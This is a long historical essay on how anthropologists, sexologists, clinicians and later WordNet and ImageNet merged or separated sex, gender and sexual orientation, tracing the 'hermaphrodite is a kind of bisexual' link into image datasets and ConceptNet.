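Between 1935 and 1950, the University of California published 26 instalments of *Culture Element Distributions*, most of them lists of customs among the Native peoples of western North America. Alfred Kroeber, the leading anthropologist at Berkeley, directed the survey, and graduate students gathered some of the data, according to the catalogue of Berkeley's *Ethnological Documents of the Department and Museum of Anthropology*. A fieldworker took a list of hundreds or thousands of customs to one or two people in each group, many of them elderly, and marked each item as present, absent or doubtful. Statisticians could then use the marks to calculate how similar any two peoples were. "Berdaches" was an item on many of the lists, alongside hunting, pottery and funerals.

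*Notes on Culture Element Distributions* (2025) transcribes the entries on women. The most revealing come from the Northern Paiute list, which Omer C. Stewart compiled and published as *Culture Element Distributions. XIV* (1941). The list has fourteen columns, including one each for the neighbouring Washo and Achomawi. "Female berdache" is present in all fourteen, but the items below it vary much more between columns.

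| Item under "female berdache" | Columns marked present, out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Sterile | 14 |
| Wears man's dress | 5 |
| Does man's work | 5 |
| Lives with a woman | 4 |
| Has male organs | 2 |
| Marries a woman | 2 |

In seven columns, the informants denied everything in the table except sterility. This is because, according to Stewart's notes, the Paiute word *tüvasa*, which he gave as an equivalent of "berdache", meant any sterile person as well as the people he considered transvestites. One informant used it for a married man who could not father children. A map of "female berdaches" drawn from this list would cover the whole region, but in half of the columns they may just have been women who could not have children.

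The plus sign had other meanings elsewhere. For the Southern Tonto Apache it stood for "lazy men and women who wanted to cohabit with own sex", and for the Papago it stood for women who hunted, fought and never married, one of whom was a cowboy in 1935. A man from a neighbouring people supplied the plus for the Wiyot. Stewart's list describes Achomawi female berdaches as wearing men's clothes, but a list that Erminie Voegelin published a year later describes them as wearing women's clothes. Julian Steward, who compiled the Nevada Shoshone list, warned that several of his cases were probably the same person in Elko.

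The compilers asked about dress, work, organs and marriage separately, and they printed the answers. A careful reader can therefore distinguish the traits grouped under the heading, much as a reader of Krafft-Ebing can consider the details of a case, not just its grade. But a statistician comparing two tribes would count only the plus signs and lose this information.

*Neither Man nor Woman* (Schnarch, 1992) cites a survey by Charles Callender and Lee Kochems that found the berdache role in 113 North American societies and an explicit report of its absence in only nine. Schnarch doubts even those nine, because some informants had denied the role in societies that certainly had it. Christian converts might well have been embarrassed to admit it. But if one elderly informant's denial is weak evidence, so is one informant's claim that the role existed, especially in a neighboring group. Modoc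 and Maidu informants, for example, denied that their own groups had transvestites but said that the Achomawi and Klamath did.

### An attempt to fix the word

In "A Note on Berdache" (1955), Henry Angelino and Charles Shedd complained that other anthropologists used "berdache" interchangeably with "hermaphrodite", "homosexual" and "transvestite". They proposed to keep it for a person of definite physical sex, male or female, who took on the role and status of the opposite sex, and whose community saw them that way. The term would no longer cover people with ambiguous genitals, people who merely wore the other sex's clothes, or men whose only distinction was that they slept with men.

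The new rule was an improvement and would have excluded the sterile Paiute women. But it made the English categories cleaner by awkwardly splitting a Navajo category in two, since it allowed Hill's "pretend" *nádleehí* to be berdaches but not the "real" ones.

The rule did not last, either. Schnarch's 1992 summary of the literature again described a berdache as someone "usually male but sometimes female or intersexed". The early American gay press was interested in the subject but did not reprint the note containing the definition. In January 1960, *Mattachine Review*, a magazine of the homosexual rights movement, published *Homosexuality Among the American Indians and Other Native Peoples of the World* by Stewart (1960), who had compiled the Paiute list. His material on dress, work and sterility thus reached readers who were interested in sexual orientation. A year earlier, W. Dorr Legg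 had used the berdache to question the theory of sexual inversion, as OutHistory's *Legg's "Berdache and Theories of Sexual Inversion," 1959* recounts.

### Kenya and India

Some anthropologists who wrote about intermediate people relied on anatomy instead of guessing from clothes. Edgerton (1964), in *Pokot Intersexuality*, studied people among the Pokot of western Kenya whose genitals were ambiguous from birth. The Pokot called them *sererr*. Boys and girls became adults through a genital operation, which a *sererr* could not undergo in the usual way, and so a *sererr* could not fully become a man or a woman. Both the Pokot and Edgerton based their category on anatomy. Readers may distrust reports of "hermaphrodites" after Simms, but they would be wrong to dismiss this one.

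In British India, officials rather than anthropologists classified hijras, and the police enforced the classification. Hijras are members of South Asian communities who wear women's clothes and traditionally perform at births and weddings. Most were raised as boys, some undergo castration, and some are intersex. The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 treated them as "eunuchs", which it defined as males who admitted to being impotent or clearly appeared so on medical inspection. The authorities could register a eunuch whom they reasonably suspected of kidnapping or castrating children, or of sex "against the order of nature". A registered eunuch who wore women's clothes in public could be arrested without a warrant and imprisoned for up to two years.

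The law thus defined the group by a bodily test, registered people on suspicion of crime or sexual conduct, and punished them for their clothing. None of this depended on a hijra's own account of who she was. Simms's note also mentions an Indian agent (the US government's representative on the reservation) who tried to make the three Crow dress as men by threatening to punish them, but failed.

### Third gender, gay role or neither

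From the 1970s, scholars increasingly argued that the old vocabulary was inadequate. They suggested that if a society gave these people their own name, work, dress and ceremonies, perhaps they were neither men nor women. Schnarch argues that "male" and "female" berdaches should count as third and fourth genders. He starts from what he calls folk classification, meaning the categories a community itself uses, and treats the number of genders as varying between communities. He adds that any label for a couple's orientation depends on which gender the observer assigns to each partner.

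In Thomas's account, the Navajo traditionally had five genders: women, men, "true" *nádleehí*, masculine females and feminine males. A relationship between a man and a feminine male was heterosexual in Navajo terms, and one between two feminine males was inconceivable. Most European observers would have called both relationships homosexual.

The German anthropologist Sabine Lang also reads the record as evidence of multiple genders. The record is thin for such a large claim, particularly about women. *Notes on Culture Element Distributions* identifies a small error by Lang, who takes the remark "Because born that way" to be about women although it belongs to an item about men. *Female-bodied Nadle* points out that Thomas's masculine female is the reverse of his feminine male in every trait, and asks whether he had separate evidence for her. Thomas says that elders alluded to her ceremonial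 role but would not explain it to him.

Stephen Murray objected more generally that if distinctive dress, a special occupation, a name and an association with wealth are enough to make a gender, then a basketball superstar might have one too.

Roscoe preferred to call the berdache role a traditional gay role. Part of his evidence was that Zuni people had replaced the old word *lhamana* with one they used to mean "homosexual". He also drew on conversations with gay and lesbian Native Americans, who saw a continuity between the old role and their own lives. They disliked "homosexual" as too narrow and preferred "gay". These conversations are good evidence about the people he spoke to but weaker evidence about the role in 1880, because people who already called themselves gay were the most likely to see the connection.

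Epple (1998), in *Coming to Terms with Navajo "nádleehí"*, rejected "gay" and "third gender" along with "berdache". She had spent seven years learning from *nádleehí* and other Navajo teachers. Her *nádleehí* teachers were all male, between 20 and 40, and usually called one another "she". "Gay" is an awkward definition because some had had relationships with women, some were celibate, and the teachers' male partners generally counted as ordinary masculine men.

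Epple's main objection is that each of the labels defines a person by traits sorted into male and female, which only works if "male" and "female" mean the same thing in every situation. In the Navajo philosophy that her teachers explained to her, everything is both. The Sun, for example, is the male partner of the Moon, but it is also female because it makes food grow. Every man and every woman is also both, and which side matters depends on the circumstances. Saying that *nádleehí* combine male and female therefore does not distinguish them from anyone else.

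Epple's interviews support at least part of this. One teacher, BH, told her "I am a complete woman, just without the vagina", said she was gay and comfortable with it, and later said she would rather have a woman than a "queen" as a partner. Another said, "I'm a man and am attracted to men." A form that let each person tick only one box would be wrong about BH whichever box she chose. Separate questions about identity and attraction would describe her more accurately, although her answers changed as she and Epple got to know each other.

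Epple cautions that her account may not apply to deeply traditional *nádleehí* or to women, and that Navajo people disagree among themselves. They disagree, for example, about how many genders there are. Thomas counts five, or six with a further category of warrior women, while one of Epple's interviewees said there were two, "male and female—no others".

By then many Native people had chosen their own word, "two-spirit", which came out of a 1990 conference of gay and lesbian Native Americans and First Nations people in Winnipeg, according to *Two-Spirit, The American Third Sex* (2010). It deliberately merges gay, lesbian and transgender people and those who cross-dress under one label, and it puts being Native first, partly because many of them had faced racism in white gay communities. Epple accepts it as a name that people give themselves but not as a research category, since her *nádleehí*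 teachers did not use it. Thomas would apply it only to Navajo people who have chosen it. He warns that a literal Navajo translation could mean someone with one living spirit and one dead one.

### Whose category was it?

The strongest defence of the anthropologists is that some of the peoples they studied already used a merged category. Navajo speakers used one word for people born with ambiguous genitals and people who lived across gender lines. One of Epple's teachers thought that the word had started with the first group and spread to the second, and that the difference had not mattered much because both often received respect. The Northern Paiute went further by predicting a boy's fertility from his choice of tools, a practice they had not learned from Europeans. To find out whether a boy was *tüvasa*, adults put him on dry grass between a bow and arrows and a set of women's tools, and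 set the grass alight. If he snatched up the women's tools as he fled, he would "be funny and never make babies".

The defence applies to Hill, who reported one Navajo word because there was one, and who also reported the distinction within it. It does not apply to Simms, who based a claim about anatomy on needlework and a deep-rooted preference for women's clothes. It applies only partly to the checklists. "Sterile, or lives like the other sex" may have been a valid Paiute category, but it was not the Tonto or Papago one, and the single heading made all three look like the same custom.

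A merged word can also convey less about a person's body when a community uses it than when an anthropologist does. Another of Epple's teachers explained that people did not usually talk about genitals, so only the immediate family might know whether someone was a "real" *nádleehí*. Neighbours could use the word, and treat the person accordingly, without knowing. A foreign reader who saw "hermaphrodite" in an anthropologist's account would suppose that it described the person's genitals.

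Modern readers can make the opposite mistake when they correct the old texts. The Lakota word *koshkalaka* does not mean "lesbian", although some writers have claimed it does. The Lakota anthropologist Beatrice Medicine waited more than ten years to say so because she feared being accused of hostility to lesbians. Replacing "hermaphrodite" with "gay" or "transgender" throughout Hill's article would likewise remove the people the Navajo called the real *nádleehí*.

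## How medicine and psychology separated the variables

Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist who had spent about two decades classifying gall wasps, thought that doctors had explained homosexuality before they had described it. In *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* (1948), Kinsey, Pomeroy and Martin objected to calling it "intersexuality", "the third sex" or "psychosexual hermaphroditism". All these terms imply that people attracted to their own sex are partly of the other sex, which nobody had shown.

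Kinsey and his colleagues proposed a narrower definition, in which a sexual act or response is homosexual if the people involved are of the same sex, whatever else is true of them. By this definition, both partners in sex between men were having homosexual sex, including the active partner, whom some clinicians regarded as essentially heterosexual. Kinsey's group limited "inversion" to taking the other sex's usual role during sex, which could also happen between a man and a woman.

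### Rats, hormones and a seven-point scale

The definition exposed a mistake in the evidence about hormones. Experimenters had injected rats with sex hormones and changed how often males crouched like females or females mounted like males. They called this behaviour homosexual, and many clinicians concluded that hormones controlled whether a person was homosexual. But the experimenters had measured posture, and a male rat that had just mounted a female might crouch when another rat came up behind it. Kinsey and his co-authors knew of no evidence that the injections changed an animal's choice of partner. Men who received male hormones had sex more often, but the sex of their partners did not change.

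In 1941, Kinsey published criteria for a hormonal explanation of homosexuality. Because many men's preferences shifted during their lives, a researcher would have to show that their hormones shifted too. Some doctors also believed that men with hypospadias, in which the urethra opens on the underside of the penis, were intersexes predisposed to homosexuality. Kinsey's team found no such link in the sexual histories it collected, except perhaps in extreme cases where parents had raised the child as a girl.

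The team rated each man, for each period of his life, from 0 (exclusively heterosexual) to 6 (exclusively homosexual). They considered only his sexual contacts and what aroused him, so his voice, hips and clothes had no effect on the rating. But the scale merged behaviour and attraction, so a 2 could be either a young man who mainly desired girls but whose only experience was with other boys, or a man who reacted strongly to men but had never touched one.

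Kinsey's best-known figures are that 37 per cent of American men had at least one homosexual experience to orgasm after the start of adolescence, and that 4 per cent of white men were exclusively homosexual from then on. These figures are unreliable as national estimates because he relied on volunteers and interviewed many prisoners. His definition of orientation doesn't depend on the figures, but it requires knowing the sex of both partners, which Kinsey mostly took for granted.

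### Seven variables at Johns Hopkins

In 1955 the psychologist John Money and the psychiatrists Joan and John Hampson, all at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, began to publish studies of patients whose sex could be classified in more than one way. They separated seven variables: chromosomes, gonads, hormones, internal reproductive organs, external genitals, the sex in which the parents raised the child, and what they called gender role. They still called the patients hermaphrodites, but they abandoned the gonadal rule, under which the presence of an ovary or testis determined a patient's sex.

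These patients provided evidence that most people cannot. If a woman has typically female chromosomes, ovaries and genitals and her parents raised her as a girl, nobody can tell which of these made her think of herself as a woman. The Johns Hopkins team looked for patients in whom one bodily variable contradicted the sex of rearing, then recorded which of the two the patient's gender role matched. *The Ontogenesis of Sexual Behavior in Man* (Hampson and Hampson, 1961) updated the 1955 counts using a series of more than 110 patients.

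| Variable that contradicted the sex of rearing | Patients | Gender role matched rearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chromosomes | 20 | 20 |
| Gonads | 30 | 27 |
| Hormones | 31 | 26 |
| Internal organs | 25 | 22 |
| External genitals | 25 | 23 |

Some patients appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added up. Only seven cases in all were exceptions. The most striking comparison involved five people with ovaries, a uterus and genitals that looked partly male. Parents had raised two as boys and three as girls. The two boys grew up to be men, and one became a husband and adoptive father. The three girls were still children, and they seemed to the Hampsons like any other girls.

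Money defined gender role in 1955 as everything people say or do to show that they have "the status of boy or man, girl or woman". He added that it "includes, but is not restricted to, sexuality in the sense of eroticism". His team judged a patient's gender role from mannerisms, play, daydreams, sexual practice and the patient's own answers. Money's definition separated gender from the body but kept sexual orientation as part of gender.

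Counting sexual orientation as part of gender role affected the results. Four of the exceptions in the hormone row were women who had grown up as girls and still lived as women, but Hampson and Hampson counted their gender role as "disordered" because they showed "some degree of bisexual erotic inclination". If the team had treated orientation as an eighth variable, these four might have counted as further evidence that gender follows rearing. The team could also have asked more easily whether the women's hormones were related to their attraction to women.

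### Gender identity and the four components

According to Haig's *The Inexorable Rise of Gender and the Decline of Sex* (2004), the psychoanalysts Robert Stoller and Ralph Greenson introduced the term "gender identity" at a congress in Stockholm in 1963. Greenson defined it as "one's sense of being a member of a particular sex". Stoller later distinguished it from gender role, the behaviour others can see. The new term made it possible to describe a masculine woman who did not doubt that she was a woman, such as Ana in the earlier example. Money was less willing to separate identity from role. In 1972 he and Anke Ehrhardt called gender role the public expression of gender identity, and gender identity the private expression of gender role.

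In 1977 the psychologists Michael Shively and John De Cecco divided what they called sexual identity into four components: biological sex, gender identity, social sex-role (roughly, gender expression) and sexual orientation. Their scheme no longer treated orientation as part of gender. They also split orientation into physical and affectional preference, and proposed rating heterosexuality and homosexuality separately, so that a strong attraction to women need not imply a weak one to men, as it does on Kinsey's scale. Carla, the feminine lesbian, would probably have had a disordered gender role in the Johns Hopkins tables, but in Shively and De Cecco's scheme she is typical of women in the first three components and differs from most only in sexual orientation.

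Many psychologists continued to merge sexual orientation with gender. In the late 1970s, Michael Storms complained in *Sexual orientation and self perception* that people who discussed homosexuality focused mostly on masculinity and femininity, which are not erotic.

The word "gender" did not keep its new meaning either. Haig searched more than 30 million academic titles from 1945 to 2001 and found that Money's 1955 article was the first in the Science Citation Index to use "gender" for anything but grammar. Feminist scholars took up the word in the 1970s to distinguish social differences between men and women from biological ones, and its use spread quickly. By 2001 scientists were using it in titles more than half as often as "sex", often as a synonym. Two articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had "gender" in the title and only "sex" in the text. In 1993 the US drug regulator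 asked for studies of "gender differences" in all new drug applications.

### Surgery as treatment

Money and the Hampsons also advised doctors to choose a sex early, operate to make the child's genitals look right for that sex, and make sure the parents never wavered. *Diagnosing sex*, a history of British practice, describes the influence of these guidelines as global. Historians disagree about how new the guidelines were, and *Diagnosing sex* reports that some scholars see them as a continuation of earlier surgery and psychology.

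Surgeons cut back or removed clitorises they considered too large, and many set the limit for a newborn at about 0.9 centimetres. If a boy's penis was shorter than about 2.5 centimetres, they might remove his testes and tell his parents to raise him as a girl, because it was easier to construct a vagina than a penis. The children could not consent, the operations could damage sexual sensation, and doctors often concealed the diagnosis from them for years.

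The Hampsons' own data gave only weak support for operating early. The 25 patients whose genitals did not match the sex they were raised as had lived that way for at least eight years, and one for 47. Of these patients, 23 had a gender role that matched their upbringing, so surgery was evidently not necessary for that. The Hampsons' better argument was that many of these patients were distressed by how their bodies looked, but a distressed patient could choose an operation when older.

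Like their nineteenth-century predecessors, doctors also treated a heterosexual adult life as a sign of success. When a circumcision accident destroyed a Canadian baby's penis in 1966, a psychiatrist predicted that the boy would never consummate a marriage or have normal heterosexual relations. The boy was not intersex, but Money advised his parents to raise him as a girl, and surgeons removed his testes before he was two. Money presented the case as a success, and textbooks repeated his claim.

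### Diamond's challenge

In 1965, the biologist Milton Diamond disputed the Hampsons' conclusion that people are psychologically neutral at birth and become masculine or feminine through experience. He argued that their patients showed flexibility rather than neutrality, since a child may adapt to an upbringing despite being born with a leaning one way or the other. He also argued that intersex patients might be unusually adaptable, and that the theory had no supporting data from children who were not intersex.

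In 1997 Diamond and the psychiatrist Keith Sigmundson published a follow-up on the Canadian child. Time's *A Boy Without a Penis* reported that "Joan", as they called the child, had never adjusted to life as a girl, had returned to living as a boy, and was by then a married father. Nobody had published the failure before, and according to Time, Diamond and Sigmundson thought surgeons might have needlessly castrated dozens of other boys as a result.

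The case is strong evidence against the claim that upbringing decides gender identity, but it is only one case. In 1998 Susan Bradley and colleagues described another boy who lost his penis in infancy and whom doctors reassigned as a girl at seven months. At 26 the patient lived as a woman, had no doubt that she was one, and was attracted to both women and men. A doctor therefore cannot infer gender identity from either sex of rearing or chromosomes, and could not have inferred the second patient's orientation from her gender identity.

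### The intersex movement and the 2006 consensus

In 1993 Cheryl Chase founded the Intersex Society of North America. Surgeons had removed her clitoris when she was a small child, and she learned why only as an adult. The society called its newsletter *Hermaphrodites with Attitude*. The society's members argued that the main problems were stigma and surgery without consent. They also argued that doctors could assign a newborn as a boy or a girl without operating, whereas the Johns Hopkins guidelines had joined the two decisions.

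*Consensus statement on management of intersex disorders* (Lee, Houk and colleagues, 2006), to which Chase contributed, replaced "hermaphroditism" with "disorders of sex development" (DSD). The new term covers people whose chromosomes, gonads or anatomy developed atypically, whatever their gender identity or orientation.

The statement also replaced Klebs's classification. According to *Etiological Classification and Clinical Assessment of Children and Adolescents*, its main categories are 46,XX DSD, 46,XY DSD and sex chromosome DSD, where 46 is the usual number of chromosomes. A woman with androgen insensitivity, once classified as a "male pseudohermaphrodite", now has a 46,XY DSD. Doctors still classify her by a single bodily trait, but the label no longer includes the word "male". The new system also includes Turner and Klinefelter syndromes, which the older classifications left out, so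 a count of people with DSDs is not comparable with an older count of hermaphrodites.

Many intersex activists rejected the new term because "disorder" suggests a body that needs fixing. *DSD*'s account of the Council of Europe's debate on intersex rights also mentions complaints that "intersex" is poorly defined and sounds as if it is related to sexuality. Rey, who defends "disorders", would use precise technical terms among professionals and choose words much more carefully with patients.

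The consensus changed the vocabulary more than the treatment. According to *Recommendations for 46,XY Disorders/Differences of Sex Development Across Two Decades*, it recommended raising boys with a very small penis as boys and put function ahead of "a strictly cosmetic appearance" in genital surgery. But it did not rule out operating on children too young to consent. *Navigating Surgical Decision Making in Disorders of Sex Development (DSD)* describes a "drumbeat" of later calls for a moratorium on elective operations without the person's consent.

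### Entangled variables

Some scientists think a list of separate variables gives a false picture of how people develop. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling uses bones as an example. Men's and women's bones differ on average, and a doctor would normally call that a sex difference. But bones also respond to diet, exercise and sunlight, and many societies give boys and girls different amounts of each, so nobody can divide an adult woman's skeleton into a part due to sex and a part due to gender.

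The psychologist Sari van Anders writes "gender/sex" for features like this. In an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2015, actors played a boss firing an employee. Exercising power raised the women's testosterone, whether they played the scene in a stereotypically masculine or feminine way. Hormones were on the bodily side of the Johns Hopkins list, but in this experiment testosterone responded to behaviour that many societies encourage more in men.

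These are good reasons to doubt that each variable has a separate cause, but variables that share a cause can still be distinct. Diet affects both a child's height and weight, for example, and doctors measure the two separately.

Two variables are identical only if they match in every person, so a single reliable exception shows that they are different. Different variables can still be correlated, which only requires that knowing one changes the odds of the other in some group of people. The correlation can also vary from group to group. Chromosomes and gender match for nearly everyone in the general population, so a doctor who assumed that they matched would rarely be wrong in an ordinary practice. The same doctor would have been wrong about all 20 patients in the first row of the Johns Hopkins table, because the team had picked people whose upbringing contradicted their chromosomes.

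Orientation is harder to separate, because if a clerk records Bea's gender incorrectly, her recorded orientation also changes from heterosexual to gay. Recording "attracted to men" avoids that problem but doesn't specify whether the attraction is to men's bodies, to masculinity or to both. Van Anders's sexual configurations theory, also from 2015, lets people answer separately about a partner's gender and sex, or about "gender/sex" if they can't tell the two apart.

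## The hermaphrodite category in WordNet and ImageNet

By 1977 psychologists had a scheme that distinguished sex, gender and sexual orientation. WordNet, an English dictionary for computers begun at Princeton University in the 1980s, merged them again in one label, "hermaphrodite".

WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of words that the compilers considered synonyms, such as {car, auto}. Most noun synsets link to a broader one through the relation "is a kind of". Because a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal, a program can work out that a greyhound is a mammal, even if nobody entered that fact.

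Three WordNet entries are relevant here. Their definitions and links come from *hermaphrodite* in HyperDic, an online dictionary that reproduces WordNet; *bisexual* in ConceptNet; and *androgyny, bisexuality, hermaphroditism* in a Finnish copy of WordNet.

| Synset | Definition | Is a kind of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {hermaphrodite, intersex, gynandromorph, androgyne, epicene, epicene person} | Someone with "both male and female sexual characteristics and organs", whose sex is unclear at birth | {bisexual, bisexual person} |
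| {bisexual, bisexual person} | "A person who is sexually attracted to both sexes" | {sensualist} |
| {androgyny, bisexuality, hermaphroditism} | "Showing characteristics of both sexes" | {gender, sex, sexuality} |

The link from "hermaphrodite" to "bisexual person" puts a bodily trait under the name of a sexual orientation. Krafft-Ebing had done the opposite when he called attraction to both sexes "psychosexual hermaphroditism". The next link, to "sensualist", adds a judgement about character rather than merging sex, gender or orientation. It implies that bisexual people are especially devoted to pleasure.

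The synset {androgyny, bisexuality, hermaphroditism} is a merged label, as is the broader synset above it, which lists "sex", "gender" and "sexuality" as synonyms. The list of words for a hermaphrodite is slightly merged too. "Intersex" refers to the body, but "androgyne" and "epicene" can also describe someone's manner or dress, and ConceptNet lists "effeminate" as a synonym of "epicene".

### What a program concludes

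Programs treat "is a kind of" as meaning that one set is contained in a larger one, and would do so when looking up an intersex person.

1. "Intersex" and "hermaphrodite" are in the same synset, so every intersex person is a hermaphrodite.
2. Every hermaphrodite is a bisexual person.
3. Every bisexual person is, by definition, attracted to both sexes.
4. Therefore every intersex person is attracted to both sexes.

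The argument is valid, but its second premise is false. The argument implies that Ana, who is intersex and attracted only to men, is bisexual. It implies the same of all 20 intersex people in the invented population of 10,000, none of whom was gay, lesbian or bisexual. A program that uses the link to fill in someone's orientation is making a proxy inference. The inference is unusually bad because an "is a kind of" link allows no exceptions, whereas someone who guesses orientation from clothes may admit some doubt.

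The link could also make a search for articles about bisexual people return articles about intersex people, if the search tool adds all the narrower terms to its query.

WordNet separates these meanings elsewhere. In a WordNet record hosted by DanNet, the Danish wordnet project, "hermaphroditism" means only a congenital condition, and ConceptNet's *hermaphroditism* classes that sense as a birth defect. One sense of "bisexuality" likewise means only sexual activity with both men and women. But HyperDic lists just one sense of "hermaphrodite" as a noun, so a program labeling an intersex person has no better entry to choose.

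WordNet also classifies "pseudohermaphrodite" as a kind of bisexual person. The word comes from Klebs, but WordNet's definition omits his gonadal rule. The definition, in DanNet's *ili:i92321*, requires external genitals that are clearly of one sex, "hence no question about gender at birth". The quoted phrase also substitutes gender for sex, which is what people record at birth.

### Where the grouping came from

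There is no good evidence of where WordNet's compilers at Princeton got the idea that hermaphrodites are a kind of bisexual person. No known document connects their work to Krafft-Ebing's, though it is a possible source.

The old ambiguity in the word "bisexual" is a more likely explanation. Dictionary.com's entry for *bisexual* still includes a biological sense, an animal or plant with the reproductive organs of both sexes. In that sense, a hermaphrodite is a bisexual. If one compiler made the link with that meaning in mind and another wrote a definition about attraction, they would have produced the present entry without either believing anything strange about intersex people. The synset {androgyny, bisexuality, hermaphroditism} fits this account, since its definition, "showing characteristics of both sexes", is close to the biological sense.

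The other entries fit the biological sense of "bisexual" less well. The third kind of bisexual person in WordNet is "switch-hitter", which DanNet records as slang for a bisexual person, and "sensualist" is not a word for a hermaphroditic animal such as a snail. Whoever placed those words was thinking of sexual orientation. The ambiguity of "bisexual" may explain how the mistake began, but someone should have noticed it when the slang was added.

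### From WordNet to ImageNet

ImageNet, presented in 2009, was an attempt to illustrate the nouns in WordNet with photographs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team built it. For each synset, the team queried several image search engines, using extra search terms and translations into other languages. Only about one result in ten matched the synset, so the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check the results. A worker saw a word, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. Pictures that enough workers accepted went into the dataset.

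ImageNet contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were kinds of people. Having workers check photographs against a category works well for Burmese cats, but for "hermaphrodite" the workers had to judge from a photograph whether a stranger had both male and female organs and whether the stranger's sex had been unclear at birth.

Workers would probably have approved some pictures anyway. Yang and colleagues note that people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, although most Bahamians don't usually dress that way. A search for "hermaphrodite" would likely over-represent people who look androgynous, and a worker who approved their pictures would be guessing sex characteristics from gender expression.

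In 2009 the team tried to keep offensive categories out by removing every synset whose definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". The definition of "hermaphrodite" contains none of these words, and "switch-hitter" is labeled only as "slang".

### *Excavating AI* and ImageNet Roulette

Few people looked at the person categories for the next ten years. Then the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined them in *Excavating AI* (2019). They report that "Hermaphrodite" was under Person > Sensualist > Bisexual, next to "Pseudohermaphrodite" and "Switch Hitter", just as in WordNet. Elsewhere in the tree, the only sexed categories under "human body" were male and female. ImageNet therefore had no place for an intersex body except as a type of bisexual person.

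One of the photographs labeled "hermaphrodite" was of the actor Sigourney Weaver. Crawford and Paglen don't say how it got that label, but the workers who approved it had only a picture to judge by, and ImageNet's workforce was sorting an average of 50 images a minute.

They also trained an image classifier only on the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector found the faces and the classifier chose a category for each one. The site returned the photograph with a box around each face and the label beside it. If the detector found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

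ImageNet Roulette showed that a model trained on insulting labels will apply them to strangers. Its makers designed it to go wrong, so it isn't evidence that any commercial product applied such labels. Crawford and Paglen give no example of it labeling a visitor a hermaphrodite.

ImageNet no longer included the category when Crawford and Paglen's essay appeared in September 2019. Stanford University, which hosted ImageNet, had taken about 1.2 million pictures of people offline that January, and the essay lists "Hermaphrodite" among the categories deleted by 24 January. Crawford and Paglen had backed up the dataset before most of the deletions.

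### The clean-up

Yang and colleagues, who included two of ImageNet's creators, published their plan for the person categories in December 2019. Twelve graduate students first marked each category as safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" covered slurs and "sensitive" labels, such as those classifying people by religion or sexual orientation. Online workers then rated the safe categories from 1 to 5 for how easily the word brought a picture to mind. The team recommended against training models on any that scored below 4.

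| | Categories | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

The clean-up removed the "hermaphrodite" label but did not correct WordNet's mistake of placing it under "bisexual". Any category under "bisexual" is treated as classifying people by orientation, and therefore as sensitive, whether or not it belongs there.

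The rating scale was also a poor test of what a photograph can show. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because people can easily picture a daughter, but a photograph of a woman doesn't show whose daughter she is. Yang and colleagues admit this problem, and they found that a classifier can do far better than chance even on categories that are harder to picture. Their classifier, trained on 143 safe categories, was right 63.8 per cent of the time on the easily pictured ones and 53.0 per cent on the others, while a random guess would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. On "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, it reached 89 per cent because many of the pictures were of old artefacts. A classifier could have scored well on "hermaphrodite" in the same way, by learning whatever the search engines' pictures had in common.

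The team then had workers label the apparent gender of people in the remaining pictures as "Male", "Female" or "Unsure", so that users could balance the dataset. "Unsure" was a small catch-all category, covering both pictures with unclear visual cues and "people with diverse gender expression". A blurred photograph of a man and a sharp one of an androgynous woman could both be labelled "Unsure".

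### Did any model learn the label?

Most research with ImageNet did not use this category. The annual ImageNet competition, which made the dataset famous, used 1,000 categories. Only three of them described people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so a model trained on the competition's categories could not have labelled anyone a hermaphrodite.

But many later models were trained on the full dataset. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) checked 65 models in a widely used library of pretrained image models. Only one was trained on the cleaned version from 2021. Another 62 were trained on the 2011 version or company copies of it, which kept the old person categories, presumably including "hermaphrodite". Twenty of the 65 models came out after the cleaned version.

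This usually has little effect on the finished model. Developers generally use the full dataset for pretraining, the first round of training, which teaches a model to recognise shapes, textures and objects. They then replace the part that outputs labels and retrain the model for a specific task, such as spotting faults in machine parts. The retrained model cannot output the old label, although the pictures under that label may have slightly affected the rest of the model. A model that keeps its original outputs could still produce the label.

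There is little evidence either way about whether a deployed system ever labelled a person "hermaphrodite" because of ImageNet. Luccioni and Crawford point out that outsiders cannot tell how many commercial systems used the dataset.

### The copies

WordNet's entries have spread further than ImageNet's pictures. ConceptNet, a free network of everyday knowledge that programmers use to help software relate words to one another, imports data from WordNet, Wiktionary and other sources. In version 5.8, ConceptNet lists *hermaphrodite* as a type of bisexual, with "androgyne" and "intersex" as synonyms and "berdache" and "genderqueer" as related terms. The page therefore groups the sexologists' word, the anthropologists' word and a present-day gender identity. Listing terms as related doesn't imply that they mean the same thing, but listing *hermaphrodite* as a type of bisexual implies that every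 hermaphrodite is bisexual.

The mistake also spread to other languages. Compilers of new wordnets have often translated the English synsets, which saves years of work but carries over the English groupings. ConceptNet's *androgyny* shows the merged concept in Catalan, Basque, Persian, Finnish, French, Galician, Indonesian and Italian. In Finnish, *biseksuaalisuus* (bisexuality) and *hermafrodismi* (hermaphroditism) are therefore listed as synonyms. The concept also has its own number in the index that connects wordnets across languages, as DanNet's *ili:i63325* shows. Correcting the Finnish entry wouldn't change the others.

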